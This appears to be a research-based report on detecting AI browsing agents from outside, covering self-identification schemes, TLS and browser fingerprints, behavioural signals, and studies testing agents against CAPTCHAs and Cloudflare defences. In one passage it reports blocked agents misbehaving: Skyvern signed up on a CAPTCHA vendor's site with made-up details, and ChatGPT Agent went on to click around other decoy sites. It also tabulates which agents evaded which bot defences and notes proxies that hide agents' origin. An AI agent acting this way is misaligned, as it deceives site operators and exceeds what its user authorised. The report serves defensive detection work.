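# Detecting AI agents from outside, without their cooperation

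## What does it mean to detect an AI agent without its cooperation?

An AI agent is software in which a language model, running in a loop, chooses actions that tools then carry out. Agents shop, fill in forms, and write and run code, and some attack computer networks. Detecting an agent from outside means noticing it without help from the agent, the people who run it or the company that built it. Website owners want to do this so they can control access, count their human readers accurately or charge machines for content. Employers want to know what is running on their laptops, and network defenders want to know what is attacking their networks.

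Automated programs, or bots, were visiting websites long before AI agents existed. Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for a large share of websites, and the security firm Thales estimate that bots make up 30% to 50% of all web traffic. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) cite those estimates in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* and sort bots by how they work. The simplest bots request raw pages without opening a browser, others drive a real browser from a fixed script, and the newest take instructions in ordinary language and use a language model to decide what to click. In *The age of agents*, a Cloudflare announcement from August 2025, Lee also distinguishes crawlers, which repeat one job for the company that owns them, from agents, which do whatever their current user asks.

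### The agent, its model and its harness

In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) define an agent for detection work by three features. It connects to a language model, either over the internet or on the same machine. It runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions. It also has tools that act on its surroundings, such as a browser, the file system or a shell (a program that runs typed commands). This definition covers both commercial products and home-made scripts of a few dozen lines.

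The model is the neural network that takes in text, and often images, and produces text. It cannot open a web page on its own. The harness is the program around it, which gives the model instructions and a list of tools, carries out the action the model's output calls for, and feeds the result back. The same model can run in many harnesses, and the user of a harness can often switch models by changing a single setting. An outsider therefore observes the model only through what a harness does with its output, which makes it harder to identify the model from its behaviour.

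Some definitions of an AI agent are stricter. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, includes a system only if it can reliably make at least three tool calls on its own, change things in its environment and handle vague instructions. A chatbot that fetches one page to answer a question would not qualify. But site owners and researchers often count its traffic as agent traffic, so a figure for "AI agents" may mostly count simple page fetchers.

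### One booking and its traces

Suppose someone asks an agent for a cheap return flight to New York next month. The harness sends that request to the model, along with its standing instructions and the list of tools. If the harness runs on the person's laptop and the model runs on a provider's servers, the laptop now has a process with an open, encrypted connection to the provider. The laptop's owner can find that process. A network operator in between can see that the connection exists, but the airline can't detect the agent yet.

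The model replies with a tool call to open the airline's website. The harness passes the call to a browser, which connects to the airline's server. The server can log the internet address the connection came from and the opening message of the encrypted session, whose layout depends on the software that sent it. It can also log the headers, short lines of text in which a browser gives its name and version. Once the page has loaded, scripts on it can read the browser's fonts, screen size and time zone.

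The harness then has to describe the page to the model. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, explain that some browsing agents read the page's underlying structure, some use annotated screenshots and some combine the two. The harness sends this data to the model's provider and waits for a reply with the next action, such as typing the destination, picking a date, scrolling or clicking. Wang and colleagues built a flight-booking page with text boxes, date pickers and drop-down menus, and added a script that recorded every such event. All seven of their agents finished the booking, typically within three minutes, though the open-source agent Skyvern took up to ten. With such a script, the airline would have a detailed log of how its visitor typed and clicked, without having seen the user's instruction, the harness or the model.

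Where an agent leaves traces depends on where it runs. ChatGPT Agent, for example, works in a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts, so the user's laptop runs little more than a chat window, and the airline's log records an address belonging to a hosting service. An agent that runs as an extension in the user's browser reaches the airline through the user's home connection, from the same address as the rest of the household.

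### Four places to observe from

Most published work starts from the website that the agent visits. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) lists four classes of signal that a site can use: the name the visitor declares, its network address and that address's reputation, the technical fingerprint of its connection and browser, and its behaviour over time. These signals give the site's owner a detailed view, but only of visits to that site. A honeypot, a decoy system set up to study whoever visits or attacks it, gives the same view and also lets its owner decide what the visitor encounters.

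An employer or internet provider can monitor the traffic between a user and an agent. Encryption hides the text, but *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) reports that the volume and timing of this traffic still form recognisable patterns. Canale and Soulis are less hopeful about network monitoring, at least for a company looking for agents used by its own staff. The network operator cannot tell which process opened a connection, and cannot see laptops outside the corporate network or models that run locally. Many AI providers also share their delivery network with unrelated services, so the destination address may do little to identify the service being used.

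On the computer itself, an administrator can list running processes and the programs they start, read configuration files and check what somebody has installed. This gives the most detailed view of a local agent but is useless for detecting one in the cloud. The administrator can also mistake an ordinary program for an agent, because it can start the same processes and hold the same kind of connection while talking to a service unrelated to AI.

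Evidence can also come from public records that third parties keep, such as search indexes and the edit histories of wikis. Zenity Labs' *URL Laundering by Rogue Agents* (2026) describes about a thousand agent-written messages, each encoded in a web address, that were found because search engines had indexed many of those addresses. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, and that one of them had set his own AI agent to search for the odd names and repeated phrases the agents used. This method requires no access to a server or laptop, but it works only where an agent wrote something in public and somebody else happened to save it. It also usually detects agents late. The messages in Zenity's collection entered the indexes between May and July 2026, and the company published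 in September.

### Self-identification

All of this would matter less if agents reliably declared themselves, and several schemes exist for doing so.

The oldest way for an agent to identify itself is the user-agent string, the header in which a client names its software. Google's agents send a string that looks like an ordinary Chrome browser's with the words "compatible; Google-Agent" inside it. Any client can send any string, so the header doesn't prove what sent it. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, add that an agent built on the Chromium browser may need to present itself as Chromium for pages to display properly, but also want site owners to be able to tell it apart from an ordinary browser.

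Robots.txt works in the other direction, from the website to the crawler. It is a plain text file at the top level of a site, where the owner lists rules for named crawlers. Each group of rules names one or more crawlers and the paths they may or may not visit. A crawler looks for the group with its name, or the group marked with an asterisk if there is none, and obeys the most specific rule that matches the page it wants. The file can't enforce these rules. Koster, Illyes and colleagues write in *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, the standard that defines the format, that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". Google and OpenAI also treat the rules as meant for crawlers, not for software acting on a person's request. Google writes that its user-triggered fetchers "generally ignore robots.txt rules", and OpenAI that the rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User, the fetcher that opens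 pages when a ChatGPT user asks a question. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*, OpenAI's documentation used to include ChatGPT-User among the bots that robots.txt governs. OpenAI changed the wording without giving site owners a say.

Operators can also publish a list of the internet addresses their agents use, so that a site can check whether an agent claiming the operator's name is using a listed address. An address is much harder to fake than a name. This method suits large companies with their own servers. Meunier and Major note that dedicated address blocks are expensive and slow to acquire, and that little connects a rented cloud machine's address to the business renting it. The method doesn't work for agents running on home computers.

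Web Bot Auth, the newest scheme, replaces the list of addresses with cryptographic signatures. The operator creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and publishes the public one at a web address it controls. The agent's software uses the private key to sign each request. The signature covers at least the site's name, a pointer to the public key, a creation time and an expiry time. The software sends the signature, a description of what it covers and the pointer as three extra headers. The site's server, or a company such as Cloudflare that receives requests on its behalf, fetches the public key, checks the signature and keeps the key for later requests. Nobody can forge a new signature without the private key, but somebody who intercepts a signed request may be able to reuse it on the same site until it expires, so the draft recommends a lifetime of no more than 24 hours.

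The scheme is still new. The text by Meunier and Major, dated 1 September 2026, is a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards. Cloudflare's first signing participants, in August 2025, were ChatGPT agent, Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Of the 30 products in the index by Staufer and colleagues, only ChatGPT agent signed its requests at the end of that year. On 4 May 2026, Google published instructions for its own trial, according to its *Changelog*.

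All of these schemes are voluntary. An operator can decline to take part. Staufer and colleagues found that 7 of their 30 products publish both stable user-agent strings and address ranges, that 6 use Chrome-like strings and home or local connections, and that 21 have no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI. A participating operator can also choose which requests to sign. Google tells site owners in *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* that it signs only some of Google-Agent's requests and that they should fall back on checking addresses. Meunier and Major stress that a missing signature is not evidence that the sender is automated, human, or evading detection.

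AI agents also have a reason not to identify themselves, because some sites refuse those that do. In October 2026 Chen and colleagues requested pages from 4,705 popular sites, changing only the name their client gave. When it identified itself as ChatGPT-User, 21% of the sites refused it pages that they served to Chrome, compared with 0.5% when it identified itself as Firefox. In a smaller sample tested from the researchers' campus network, 61% of the refusals under AI names disappeared when the same client claimed to be Chrome. These figures overstate how often sites would refuse a large vendor's agent, because the researchers could not send requests from a vendor's published addresses. Anthropic's real fetcher, which can use such addresses, obtained 77% of the pages that sites had refused to the researchers' imitation of it. Agents that identify themselves are therefore at a disadvantage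 mainly when they come from small operators and open-source projects, which have no well-known address range.

### Is it an agent, which one, and may it do this?

"Detecting agents" often refers to three different questions. One is whether a visitor is an agent at all. This is harder to determine than whether the visitor is automated, since a fixed script in an automated browser is automated but contains no language model. A detector that labels both scripts and agents "AI agent" is only detecting automation.

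Attribution means identifying which agent is present, whether that means the product, the model inside it, or the person or company operating it. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) treats this as a separate problem from ordinary bot detection, partly because an agent's behaviour on a page varies with its user's prompt. Web Bot Auth solves a small part of the problem. A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at a certain web address signed the message, but it doesn't establish who the operator behind that address is or what they intend.

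Detection can help establish whether something is an AI agent and which agent it is, but not whether the agent is allowed to do what it is doing. That depends on what its user authorised, what the site's terms permit and what the law says. Amazon threatened legal action because Comet, an agentic browser from Perplexity, did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity argues that assistants fetching content for a user "work just like a human assistant" and need not follow robots.txt. A perfect detector would show Amazon which visits came from Comet, but it would not settle whether Perplexity's argument is right.

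### How to score a detector

Researchers report a detector's accuracy using a few standard measures. For example, a site might get 1,000 visits, 100 from agents and 900 from people or ordinary bots. A detector flags 120 visits, of which 90 are from agents and 30 are not.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of flagged visits that are agents | 90 / 120 = 75% |
| Recall | Share of agents that the detector flags | 90 / 100 = 90% |
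| F1 score | Harmonic mean of precision and recall, from 0 to 1 | 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 / (0.75 + 0.90) = 0.82 |
| False-positive rate | Share of non-agents that the detector wrongly flags | 30 / 900 = 3.3% |

The F1 score is convenient for comparing detectors, but it can hide how often each kind of error occurs, which is what an owner most wants to know. If the figures were swapped, so that precision was 90% and recall 75%, F1 would stay at 0.82, but the detector would wrongly flag about 8 visits instead of 30 and miss 25 agents instead of 10. An airline afraid of turning away customers would much prefer this.

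A test's result also depends on which visitors it includes. In a closed-set test, every client belongs to a class on which the researchers trained the detector. Wang and colleagues collected 1,000 sessions from each of seven agents and 546 from people, then trained their classifier on 80% of the data and tested it on the other 20%, so every test session came from one of the eight classes in the training data. An open-set test adds kinds of clients that were not in the training data. Suppose the researchers had added 100 sessions from an eighth agent, and the classifier had assigned 60 of them to known agents and 40 to people. It would have misattributed all 100, but the closed-set score would be unchanged because it doesn't include those sessions.

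## What can a website learn from the connection and the browser?

The airline in the flight-booking example receives evidence about a visitor in a fixed order: the IP address, the opening of the encrypted session, the headers and finally the details that scripts read from the browser. A server can refuse a connection because of its address before sending anything back, but it has to serve a page before it can check the visitor's fonts.

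### The internet address

Every internet address belongs to a network operator, such as a home internet provider, a university or a company that rents out servers. A website can look up the operator, and reputation services sell labels that mark an address as part of a data centre or as a past source of abuse. Most people browse from home, work or a phone, so a data-centre address is a useful sign that a visitor may be automated.

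The network a visit comes from is a crude signal of whether the visitor is a bot. For *FP-Inconsistent*, Venugopalan, Wang and colleagues (2024) bought half a million visits from commercial bot services and checked where they came from. About 83% came from network operators that appear on public block lists, but a list of individual bad addresses covered only 16%. Blocking whole operators would stop far more bots than blocking individual addresses, but it would also block any real users who share those networks.

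Packets contain a clue to the sender's operating system, according to *JA4+ network fingerprinting* (2023) from APNIC, which allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region. Each packet has a counter that starts at 128 on Windows and at 64 on Macs, Linux machines and phones, and each router it passes through lowers the counter by one. A packet that arrives with the counter at 42 probably didn't come from a Windows machine.

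### The opening of the encrypted session

Websites encrypt their traffic with Transport Layer Security (TLS). Before encryption can begin, the visitor's software sends an unencrypted message, the Client Hello, which lists the TLS versions, encryption methods (cipher suites) and optional features (extensions) it supports. The program's TLS library usually generates this message, so a Python script and a Chrome browser send visibly different ones even if the script identifies itself as Chrome.

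JA4 is a widely used method for turning a Client Hello into a short fingerprint. Bocharov and Martinetti, in *Advancing Threat Intelligence*, a Cloudflare post from 2024, take apart the one that Chrome on Linux then produced, t13d1516h2_8daaf6152771_02713d6af862:

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| t | The connection uses TCP, the internet's traditional transport protocol. A "q" would mean QUIC, a newer one |
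| 13 | TLS version 1.3 |
| d | The message names the domain it wants to reach |
| 15 and 16 | It lists 15 cipher suites and 16 extensions |
| h2 | The client wants to continue in HTTP/2 |
| 8daaf6152771 | A hash, or short code, computed from the sorted list of cipher suites |
| 02713d6af862 | A hash of the sorted extensions and the signature methods |

Sorting the extensions keeps their order from changing the fingerprint. JA3, which JA4 replaced, hashed the extensions in the order they arrived. After Google made Chromium-based browsers shuffle that order in early 2023, the same browser could produce a new JA3 fingerprint with every connection.

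A JA4 value identifies a library better than it identifies a program. APNIC notes that Sliver, a toolkit that attackers use, and Addigy, a product for managing Apple devices, are both written in Go and that their Client Hellos have the same JA4. Browser updates also change the values. Bocharov and Martinetti recall Cloudflare customers who blocked an unfamiliar JA3 fingerprint and then found that it belonged to a new browser release. They also warn that fingerprints "can be easily spoofed".

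### Headers and scripts

After the encrypted session is set up, the site receives the first request and its headers. Besides the user-agent string, these usually include the visitor's preferred languages, any cookies the site set earlier and the page the visitor came from. A missing header can be as informative as an unusual one. *FP-CRAWLERS* (Vastel, Rudametkin and colleagues, 2020) found that Chrome's "headless" mode, which runs without a visible window, left out the language header by default, and that some detection companies blocked visitors that lacked it. But a bot's author can easily add the header.

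Besides fonts, screen size and time zone, scripts on the page can read the number of processor cores, the amount of memory, the plugins, and whether the site has permission to use the camera or send notifications. They can also read a flag called navigator.webdriver, which a browser sets to true when automation software is controlling it. Not running the script is enough to make a program stand out. Fayolle and colleagues left the ordinary chat assistants ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity out of their experiment because they typically fetch pages with simple requests and so are trivial to detect.

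### Values that do not fit together

In an ordinary browser, all these values describe one program on one machine, so they agree. Anyone who changes one of them by hand has to change every other value that depends on it, and it is easy to miss some.

Crawl4AI is an open-source crawler that uses a language model to extract content from pages. Fayolle and colleagues ran it on a Linux laptop with version 145 of Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is built. One of the user-agent headers it sent identified the browser as Chrome 135 on Windows. A site that read only the header would have had no reason to doubt it. But a site can also read the browser's version through a JavaScript interface called userAgentData, where Crawl4AI still gave it as 145. The site could also have checked the packet counter, which should start at 128 on Windows and 64 on this laptop. Either mismatch would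 show that somebody had altered the header, but not that a language model was involved, because people and fixed scripts alter headers too.

Detection companies were looking for such contradictions long before AI agents arrived. Vastel and colleagues crawled the 10,000 most popular websites in December 2018 and found that 291 blocked crawlers, 93 of them using browser fingerprinting. One script converted a built-in browser function to text and counted the characters. The count was 33 in Chromium-based browsers and 37 in Firefox and Safari, so a visitor that claimed to be Firefox but returned 33 was not Firefox. They also found that someone who knew which attributes a script collected could evade it with little effort.

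By 2023, many services were selling automated traffic designed to pass as real visitors. Venugopalan and colleagues bought traffic from 20 of them and received 507,080 requests between September and November. Two commercial detectors, DataDome and BotD, caught 55% and 47% of the requests. Many of those that got through had implausible details. The supposed iPhones reported 83 different screen resolutions, although real iPhones have only 12. One service sold European visitors, and almost all of its IP addresses were in European time zones, but only 56% of its browsers were set to one.

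The researchers turned such impossible combinations into rules, and with these rules 48% fewer bots escaped DataDome and 45% fewer escaped BotD. The rules correctly classified 96.8% of 2,206 requests from students and wrongly flagged the other 70 or so. The researchers suspect that these false alarms came from students trying out tools that change the user-agent string.

Some AI agents produce the same kind of mismatch. Wang and colleagues ran Skyvern and four other agents on the same Mac. The other four reported Los Angeles time, but Skyvern reported New York time. However, an AI agent usually needs only one browser and can use a real one, while the commercial bots in the 2023 study had to invent thousands of different devices.

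### Twelve tools against nine protected sites

Fayolle and colleagues built ten decoy sites, one open and nine protected, to test how well common defences work against AI agents. Each site showed a large clock and a form with three fields. An agent succeeded if it submitted the form along with a code, which the page generated anew for each visit.

The researchers sent 12 tools to these sites between 28 January and 24 February 2026. Three were simple scrapers that request raw pages (cURL, wget and scrapy), and three were frameworks that drive a browser from a fixed script (Selenium, Playwright and Puppeteer). The other six used language models: OpenClaw, Claude for Chrome, Crawl4AI, BrowserUse, ChatGPT Agent and Skyvern. With 40 visits the researchers made by hand, the total was 1,449. They kept 1,383 after removing visits Cloudflare stopped before they reached the server, a few that timed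 out and two they could not match to network data.

The defences ranged from requests in robots.txt to active tests. The researchers used a filter that rejected known bot names and two CAPTCHAs, which are tests meant to separate people from machines. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 scores visitors invisibly, while Prosopo's CAPTCHA can present a challenge. Anubis, a proof-of-work system, makes the visitor's computer solve a calculation before serving the page. Cloudflare's Turnstile examines the browser silently and shows a challenge if something looks wrong. The researchers also switched on two free Cloudflare controls, Bot Fight Mode and Block AI Bots.

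The table gives the number of tools that got through each defence. An agent counts if it passed with at least one of the models and hosting arrangements tested, without any special evasion mode.

| Defence | Scrapers (of 3) | Scripted browsers (of 3) | AI agents (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Filter on bot names | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| reCAPTCHA v3 | 0 | 3 | 5 (not Skyvern) |
| Prosopo CAPTCHA | 0 | 0 | 3 (OpenClaw, Claude for Chrome, ChatGPT Agent) |
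| Anubis proof of work | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Turnstile | 0 | 0 | 5 (not ChatGPT Agent) |
| Bot Fight Mode and Block AI Bots | 3 | 3 | 5 (not Crawl4AI) |
| robots.txt, name filter, Prosopo and Anubis together | 0 | 0 | 3 (OpenClaw, Claude for Chrome, ChatGPT Agent) |
| robots.txt, name filter and all the Cloudflare tools together | 0 | 0 | 4 (OpenClaw, Claude for Chrome, BrowserUse, Skyvern) |

OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, both running Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed everything. OpenClaw did so with Claude Opus 4.5 as well.

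Proof of work stopped no agent, and there is little reason to expect it to. It adds a lot of computation to crawling millions of pages, but an agent that books one flight in a full browser can do the calculation as easily as a person's browser can. Bot Fight Mode let even cURL through. The researchers concluded from their logs that it blocks only traffic from known data centres. Their tests came from university addresses, so it might still have blocked a scraper on a rented server.

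The Prosopo CAPTCHA was the hardest single test, but its results are difficult to interpret. Claude for Chrome passed with Sonnet 4.5. BrowserUse failed with the same model, sometimes because it found the right button but could not click it, so the result can depend on the harness as well as the model. Claude for Chrome also failed when it ran Opus 4.5. The paper attributes this to a failed click, but it also reports that Claude for Chrome refused to solve the puzzle in 20 attempts, citing rules against bypassing checks for humans, and it counted refusals as blocks. Some of the CAPTCHA's success therefore came from how the developer chose to make its model behave, which a site owner can't control.

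Blocked agents did not always give up. Skyvern sometimes went to Prosopo's own website and entered made-up details to create an account. ChatGPT Agent, stuck on Turnstile's verification page, tried the other decoy sites and clicked buttons on them. A second version of the prompt, which permitted outside CAPTCHA solvers and bypass techniques, did not raise the overall success rate.

Wang and colleagues tested Cloudflare's free controls with a partly different set of agents and got a similar result. They turned on Block AI Bots and AI Crawl Control, which lets an owner block particular AI crawlers and assistants, then gave seven browsing agents the study's three tasks. The controls fully blocked only Manus, an agent owned by Meta, and the other six agents finished every task.

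Cloudflare's directory of verified bots lists Manus, so Cloudflare probably recognised it because it identified itself. Cloudflare blocked some requests under the names ClaudeBot and Perplexity-User, but these came from Anthropic's and Perplexity's servers, while the agents on the researchers' own machines continued to operate. A site owner who switched on these controls and saw blocked requests in the log could easily conclude that the controls were working. Neither study tested Cloudflare's paid bot management. Fayolle and colleagues write that the paid versions of Bot Fight Mode add controls but use the same detection technology.

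### How distinctive is each fingerprint?

An agent can pass every defence and still leave a recognisable fingerprint. To measure this, Fayolle and colleagues gave each value of each attribute a score. Suppose A is an attribute such as screen size, v is one of its values and t is a tool. The intra-tool score is the probability that the tool shows that value:

Intra(A, v, t) = P(A = v | t)

The inter-tool score is high when other tools rarely show it:

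Inter(A, v, t) = 1 − P(A = v | t′ ≠ t)

The V-score is the product of the two:

V(A, v, t) = Intra(A, v, t) × Inter(A, v, t)

ChatGPT Agent always had a screen of 1280 × 960 pixels and nothing else in the experiment did, so its intra-tool score, inter-tool score and V-score are all 1. The most distinctive JA4 value of the Chrome browser that the researchers used by hand appeared in only 9 of 20 visits, which gives an intra-tool score of 0.45. About 16% of the connections from everything else had the same value, so the inter-tool score is about 0.84 and the V-score is only 0.38.

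Because the inter-tool score pools all the other tools, the measure can give a high score to a value that two tools share completely, as long as the remaining tools lack it. For example, BrowserUse's cloud service had the same main JA4 value in two modes, and that value scores almost 0.9 for each. An attribute's A-score is the sum of its values' V-scores, so it has the same problem. JA4 has an A-score of 0.82 for the hand-operated Chrome, although several agents sent exactly the same values.

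The researchers recorded 21 different JA4 values. The opening part of each can be read with the key given earlier.

| Software behind the Client Hello | Values | Opening part | Tools that sent them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome and its relatives, over QUIC | 4 | q13d0311h3 to q13d0313h3 | Two came from hand-operated Chrome, local agents and scripted browsers alike, and two only from Puppeteer |
| Chrome and its relatives, over TCP | 6 | t13d1516h2 to t13d1518h2 | One came from hand-operated Chrome, several local agents and Skyvern. Two came only from BrowserUse's cloud, one only from Skyvern and two only from Puppeteer |
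| Firefox | 6 | q13d0314h3 to q13d0316h3, and t13d1717h2 | Hand-operated and scripted Firefox, no agents |
| ChatGPT Agent's browser | 1 | t13d2812h2 | ChatGPT Agent |
| Scrapers | 3 | t13d301000, t13d3012h2 and t13d751100 | scrapy, cURL and wget. OpenClaw matched cURL once, when it fetched a page through Python instead of the browser |
| Cloudflare's servers | 1 | t13d1412h2 | Cloudflare, when it relayed requests from cURL and wget |

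One browser can have several values because it may connect over QUIC or TCP, and because resuming an earlier session adds an extension.

Browsers in BrowserUse's cloud reported themselves as Chrome 144, but their most common JA4 value matches the one that Bocharov and Martinetti recorded from Chrome in 2024. The researchers' own Chrome 144 sent a different value when it connected over TCP. A site could also flag this possible contradiction if it kept an up-to-date record of what each Chrome release sends.

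### Can a classifier tell the tools apart?

Fayolle and colleagues then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to identify the tool behind a visit. They left out the simple scrapers, leaving 1,370 fingerprints. They trained the classifier on 80% of these and tested it on the rest, repeating this ten times with different random splits.

| Information used | Accuracy | F1 score |
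|---|---|---|
| TLS only | 0.454 | 0.415 |
| Internet address and operator only | 0.596 | 0.540 |
| Address and TLS | 0.806 | 0.791 |
| Browser fingerprint only | 0.931 | 0.931 |
| All three | 0.993 | 0.993 |

TLS alone identified ChatGPT Agent perfectly but did not reliably distinguish the tools that ran on the researchers' laptops. Adding the IP address separated all the cloud agents, but the local tools still overlapped because they shared a network and a browser. Only the details that scripts read from the browser separated the local tools.

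The score of 0.993 came from an easy, closed-set test, so it doesn't show that the problem is nearly solved. The human class consisted of 40 visits that the researchers made themselves on two Linux laptops. Each test therefore contained about eight human visits, which is far too few to estimate how often the classifier would mistake a real customer for an agent.

Some of the differences the classifier learned may also come from the laboratory setup. The most distinctive screen size was 2560 × 1440 for the human visits and 1920 × 1080 for OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, which could simply reflect which monitor was connected. The researchers also applied their method to four months of unsolicited visits and found no clear match with any of the agents. Those visits were mostly from scrapers, search crawlers and security scanners, so they didn't test whether the classifier could recognise an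 agent outside the laboratory.

### Agents in the cloud and agents at home

Cloud agents are easier to detect because a company that runs them on thousands of identical virtual machines gives them all the same fingerprint. ChatGPT Agent always connected through a single operator's network, and reputation data marked 88% of its visits as coming from a hosting service. Fayolle and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, using separate decoy sites, both found that it had a 1280 × 960 screen and 13 processor cores. These numbers are unusual, so they clearly belong to the product. OpenAI could change them in any update, though, and site owners need them less than most fingerprints because ChatGPT Agent also signs its requests.

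Manus was almost as uniform in the tests by Wang and colleagues. It nearly always ran on Linux, with six cores, four gigabytes of memory, no installed fonts and its clock set to Coordinated Universal Time.

Some cloud services hide their IP address. Skyvern and BrowserUse advertise residential proxies, which relay traffic through household internet connections. In tests by Fayolle and colleagues, visits from the two services' default cloud versions came through 34 and 35 network operators, and reputation data marked only 1% to 2% of the visits as coming from a hosting service. These proxies change where a visitor seems to be, but a script can still read details of the visitor's machine. Skyvern's browser reported 32 processor cores, and BrowserUse's reported anything from 2 to 64. A household computer with 32 or 64 cores would be unusual.

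An agent running on its user's own computer gives a website much less evidence. OpenClaw controlled the Chrome installed on the researchers' laptops, and Claude for Chrome ran inside it as an extension. Both connected from the same networks as the people who used those laptops, sent JA4 values that hand-operated Chrome also sent, and reported the same browser version and the same eight cores. Claude for Chrome also returned a cookie that the site had seen in a human visit. Because these values are true, a site that checks them for contradictions is unlikely to find any.

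The remaining differences are small. Scripts can check which permissions a browser has granted, and Fayolle and colleagues found this attribute distinctive for every tool. BrowserUse returned "denied" for most permissions. But the results for Claude for Chrome were close to those for a person's browser, and users also change these settings themselves.

Wang and colleagues got weaker results from browser fingerprints, with an F1 score of 0.82 across seven agents and human users. OpenAI's Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome produced the same fingerprint when run on the same MacBook. The classifier always labelled it Atlas, because Atlas had run only on that machine and so accounted for most examples of that fingerprint.

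No agent in that study had the same fingerprint as a person, but the 56 student participants used their own computers, not the MacBook. The researchers warn that fingerprints could still overlap in practice. If one of those students had installed Claude for Chrome, the site might well have recorded the same fingerprint whether the student or the agent was booking the flight. It would then have had to tell them apart by how they typed, scrolled and clicked.

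## Do mouse movement, scrolling and keystroke timing give an agent away?

Even on the same laptop, Claude for Chrome and the student who installed it would fill in the airline's form differently. The student would move the pointer to the destination box, click, and type the city's name letter by letter. Claude for Chrome normally enters the whole name in one step, without pressing a key.

A script on the page can record this difference because the browser reports each action as an event. Moving the mouse produces a stream of mousemove events, and a click adds a mousedown and a mouseup. Pressing a key produces a keydown, and releasing it produces a keyup. Pasting, scrolling and changing the contents of a form field also produce events. Every event has a timestamp, so a site owner can reconstruct how fast somebody typed and what route the pointer took. A behavioural fingerprint is a summary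 of these records.

### Seven agents and 56 students

Wang and colleagues had agents and people do the same tasks on the same pages. Every visitor got a private copy of the site at a random web address, which kept stray crawlers out of the data. The visitors booked a flight, searched a shop for keyboards under $50 and put three in the cart, and read a forum thread about chatbots and posted a summary of it. The 56 students did every task three times.

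The researchers described each session with 418 features of the browser and 50 of the visitor's behaviour. Of the behavioural features, 24 describe the mouse, 16 typing and 10 scrolling. They used XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, to classify each session as one of the seven agents or a person.

| Features used | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 0.884 | 0.841 | 0.822 |
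| Behaviour | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Both | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

An F1 score of 0.999 corresponds to about one mistake in some 1,500 test sessions. The classifier recognised all seven agents, including six that had got past Cloudflare's free controls. The test included only agents the classifier had been trained on, and all the people in it were students at one university, so a real site is unlikely to get the same score. But the agents clearly behaved differently from the students and from one another, and most of the differences can be traced to the agents' software.

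### Pointers that jump to the target

All seven agents produced mouse events only when they clicked. For each click, the page recorded a single mousemove at the target, followed immediately by mousedown and mouseup. The students' mice produced continuous streams of movement, from which the researchers could calculate angles measuring how sharply each path curved. The spread of those angles was the second most important feature in the classifier that used both kinds of data.

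*Whose Agent Are You?* gives a reason not to rely on this too heavily. Its researchers recorded six agents, including screenshot-based versions of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. On a page with a text box and a button, those three moved the pointer more than 150 pixels and pressed individual keys. The researchers concluded that the pointer travelled between clicks rather than jumping. But they report the length of its path, which is the same whether the pointer glides 150 pixels or jumps that far in one event. So the two studies may not disagree, but a site cannot assume that every agent's pointer will stay still between clicks.

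A missing pointer path is also weaker evidence on a phone. When somebody taps the screen, mobile browsers generate a mousemove, a mousedown and a mouseup at that spot, so that pages written for a mouse still work. This is nearly the same sequence that Wang and colleagues recorded from agents. A site would therefore have to apply the pointer test only to visitors who appear to be using a mouse, though it can usually recognise a phone from its touch events and browser fingerprint.

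### AI or ordinary automation?

These jumps seem to come from the software that controls the browser, not from the language model. For *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026), Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated Chrome through the automation framework Playwright. A physical mouse sends the browser a stream of small movements on its way to a button, but Playwright can click the button without them.

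The researchers designed four features to capture the pauses while an agent waits for its model and the bursts of action that follow, but their detector worked without them. Using only the rate of mousemove events and the variation in how long the mouse button stayed down, it detected every agent in the test data and flagged nothing else as an agent. The pauses may be more useful for identifying the model. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) found that the time between actions was the main clue to which of 14 models was running inside a given harness.

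A fixed script that controls a browser through Playwright should leave the same gaps in the mouse data as an agent using Playwright, so the gaps alone probably can't distinguish the two. None of these experiments tested this. Wang and colleagues included no scripted bots, and Choudhary and colleagues simulated theirs by drawing feature values from statistical distributions. The crawlers in *Whose Agent Are You?* did not run the page's scripts, so they produced no behavioural data. The results show that behaviour can separate agents from people, but not that it can separate an agent from an ordinary script controlling a real browser.

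Choudhary and colleagues also tested detectors with only two labels, human and bot. They trained four on people and simulated bots, then gave them the agent sessions. Three labelled 39.1%, 34.5% and 30.0% of the agents as human. The fourth, built with XGBoost, labelled every agent as a bot. When the researchers added a third label and trained on examples of agents, the error of labelling agents as human disappeared. They dismiss XGBoost's success as a coincidence because it depended on missing scroll and mouse events, but their own three-label detector depends on much the same absences. The results suggest that a detector trained before agents were common may pass many of them as people, so its owner should add agents to the training data.

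The perfect scores also warrant some caution, because the human data came from people solving CAPTCHAs with a mouse, while the agents filled in forms, logged in and read pages. A detector could have done well just by checking for typing. The F1 score for agents stayed at 1.000 after the researchers removed every feature related to typing and scrolling, so that score did not depend on them. But the people and the agents had done different tasks, and different systems had recorded them, so some of the separation could come from those differences.

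Catching every agent can mean very little if the classifier also flags every other visitor. One of their classifiers used only the straightness of the cursor's path and found 100% of the agents, because it labeled every visitor an agent. Its precision was therefore 0.33, the share of agents in the test set.

### Scrolling in jumps

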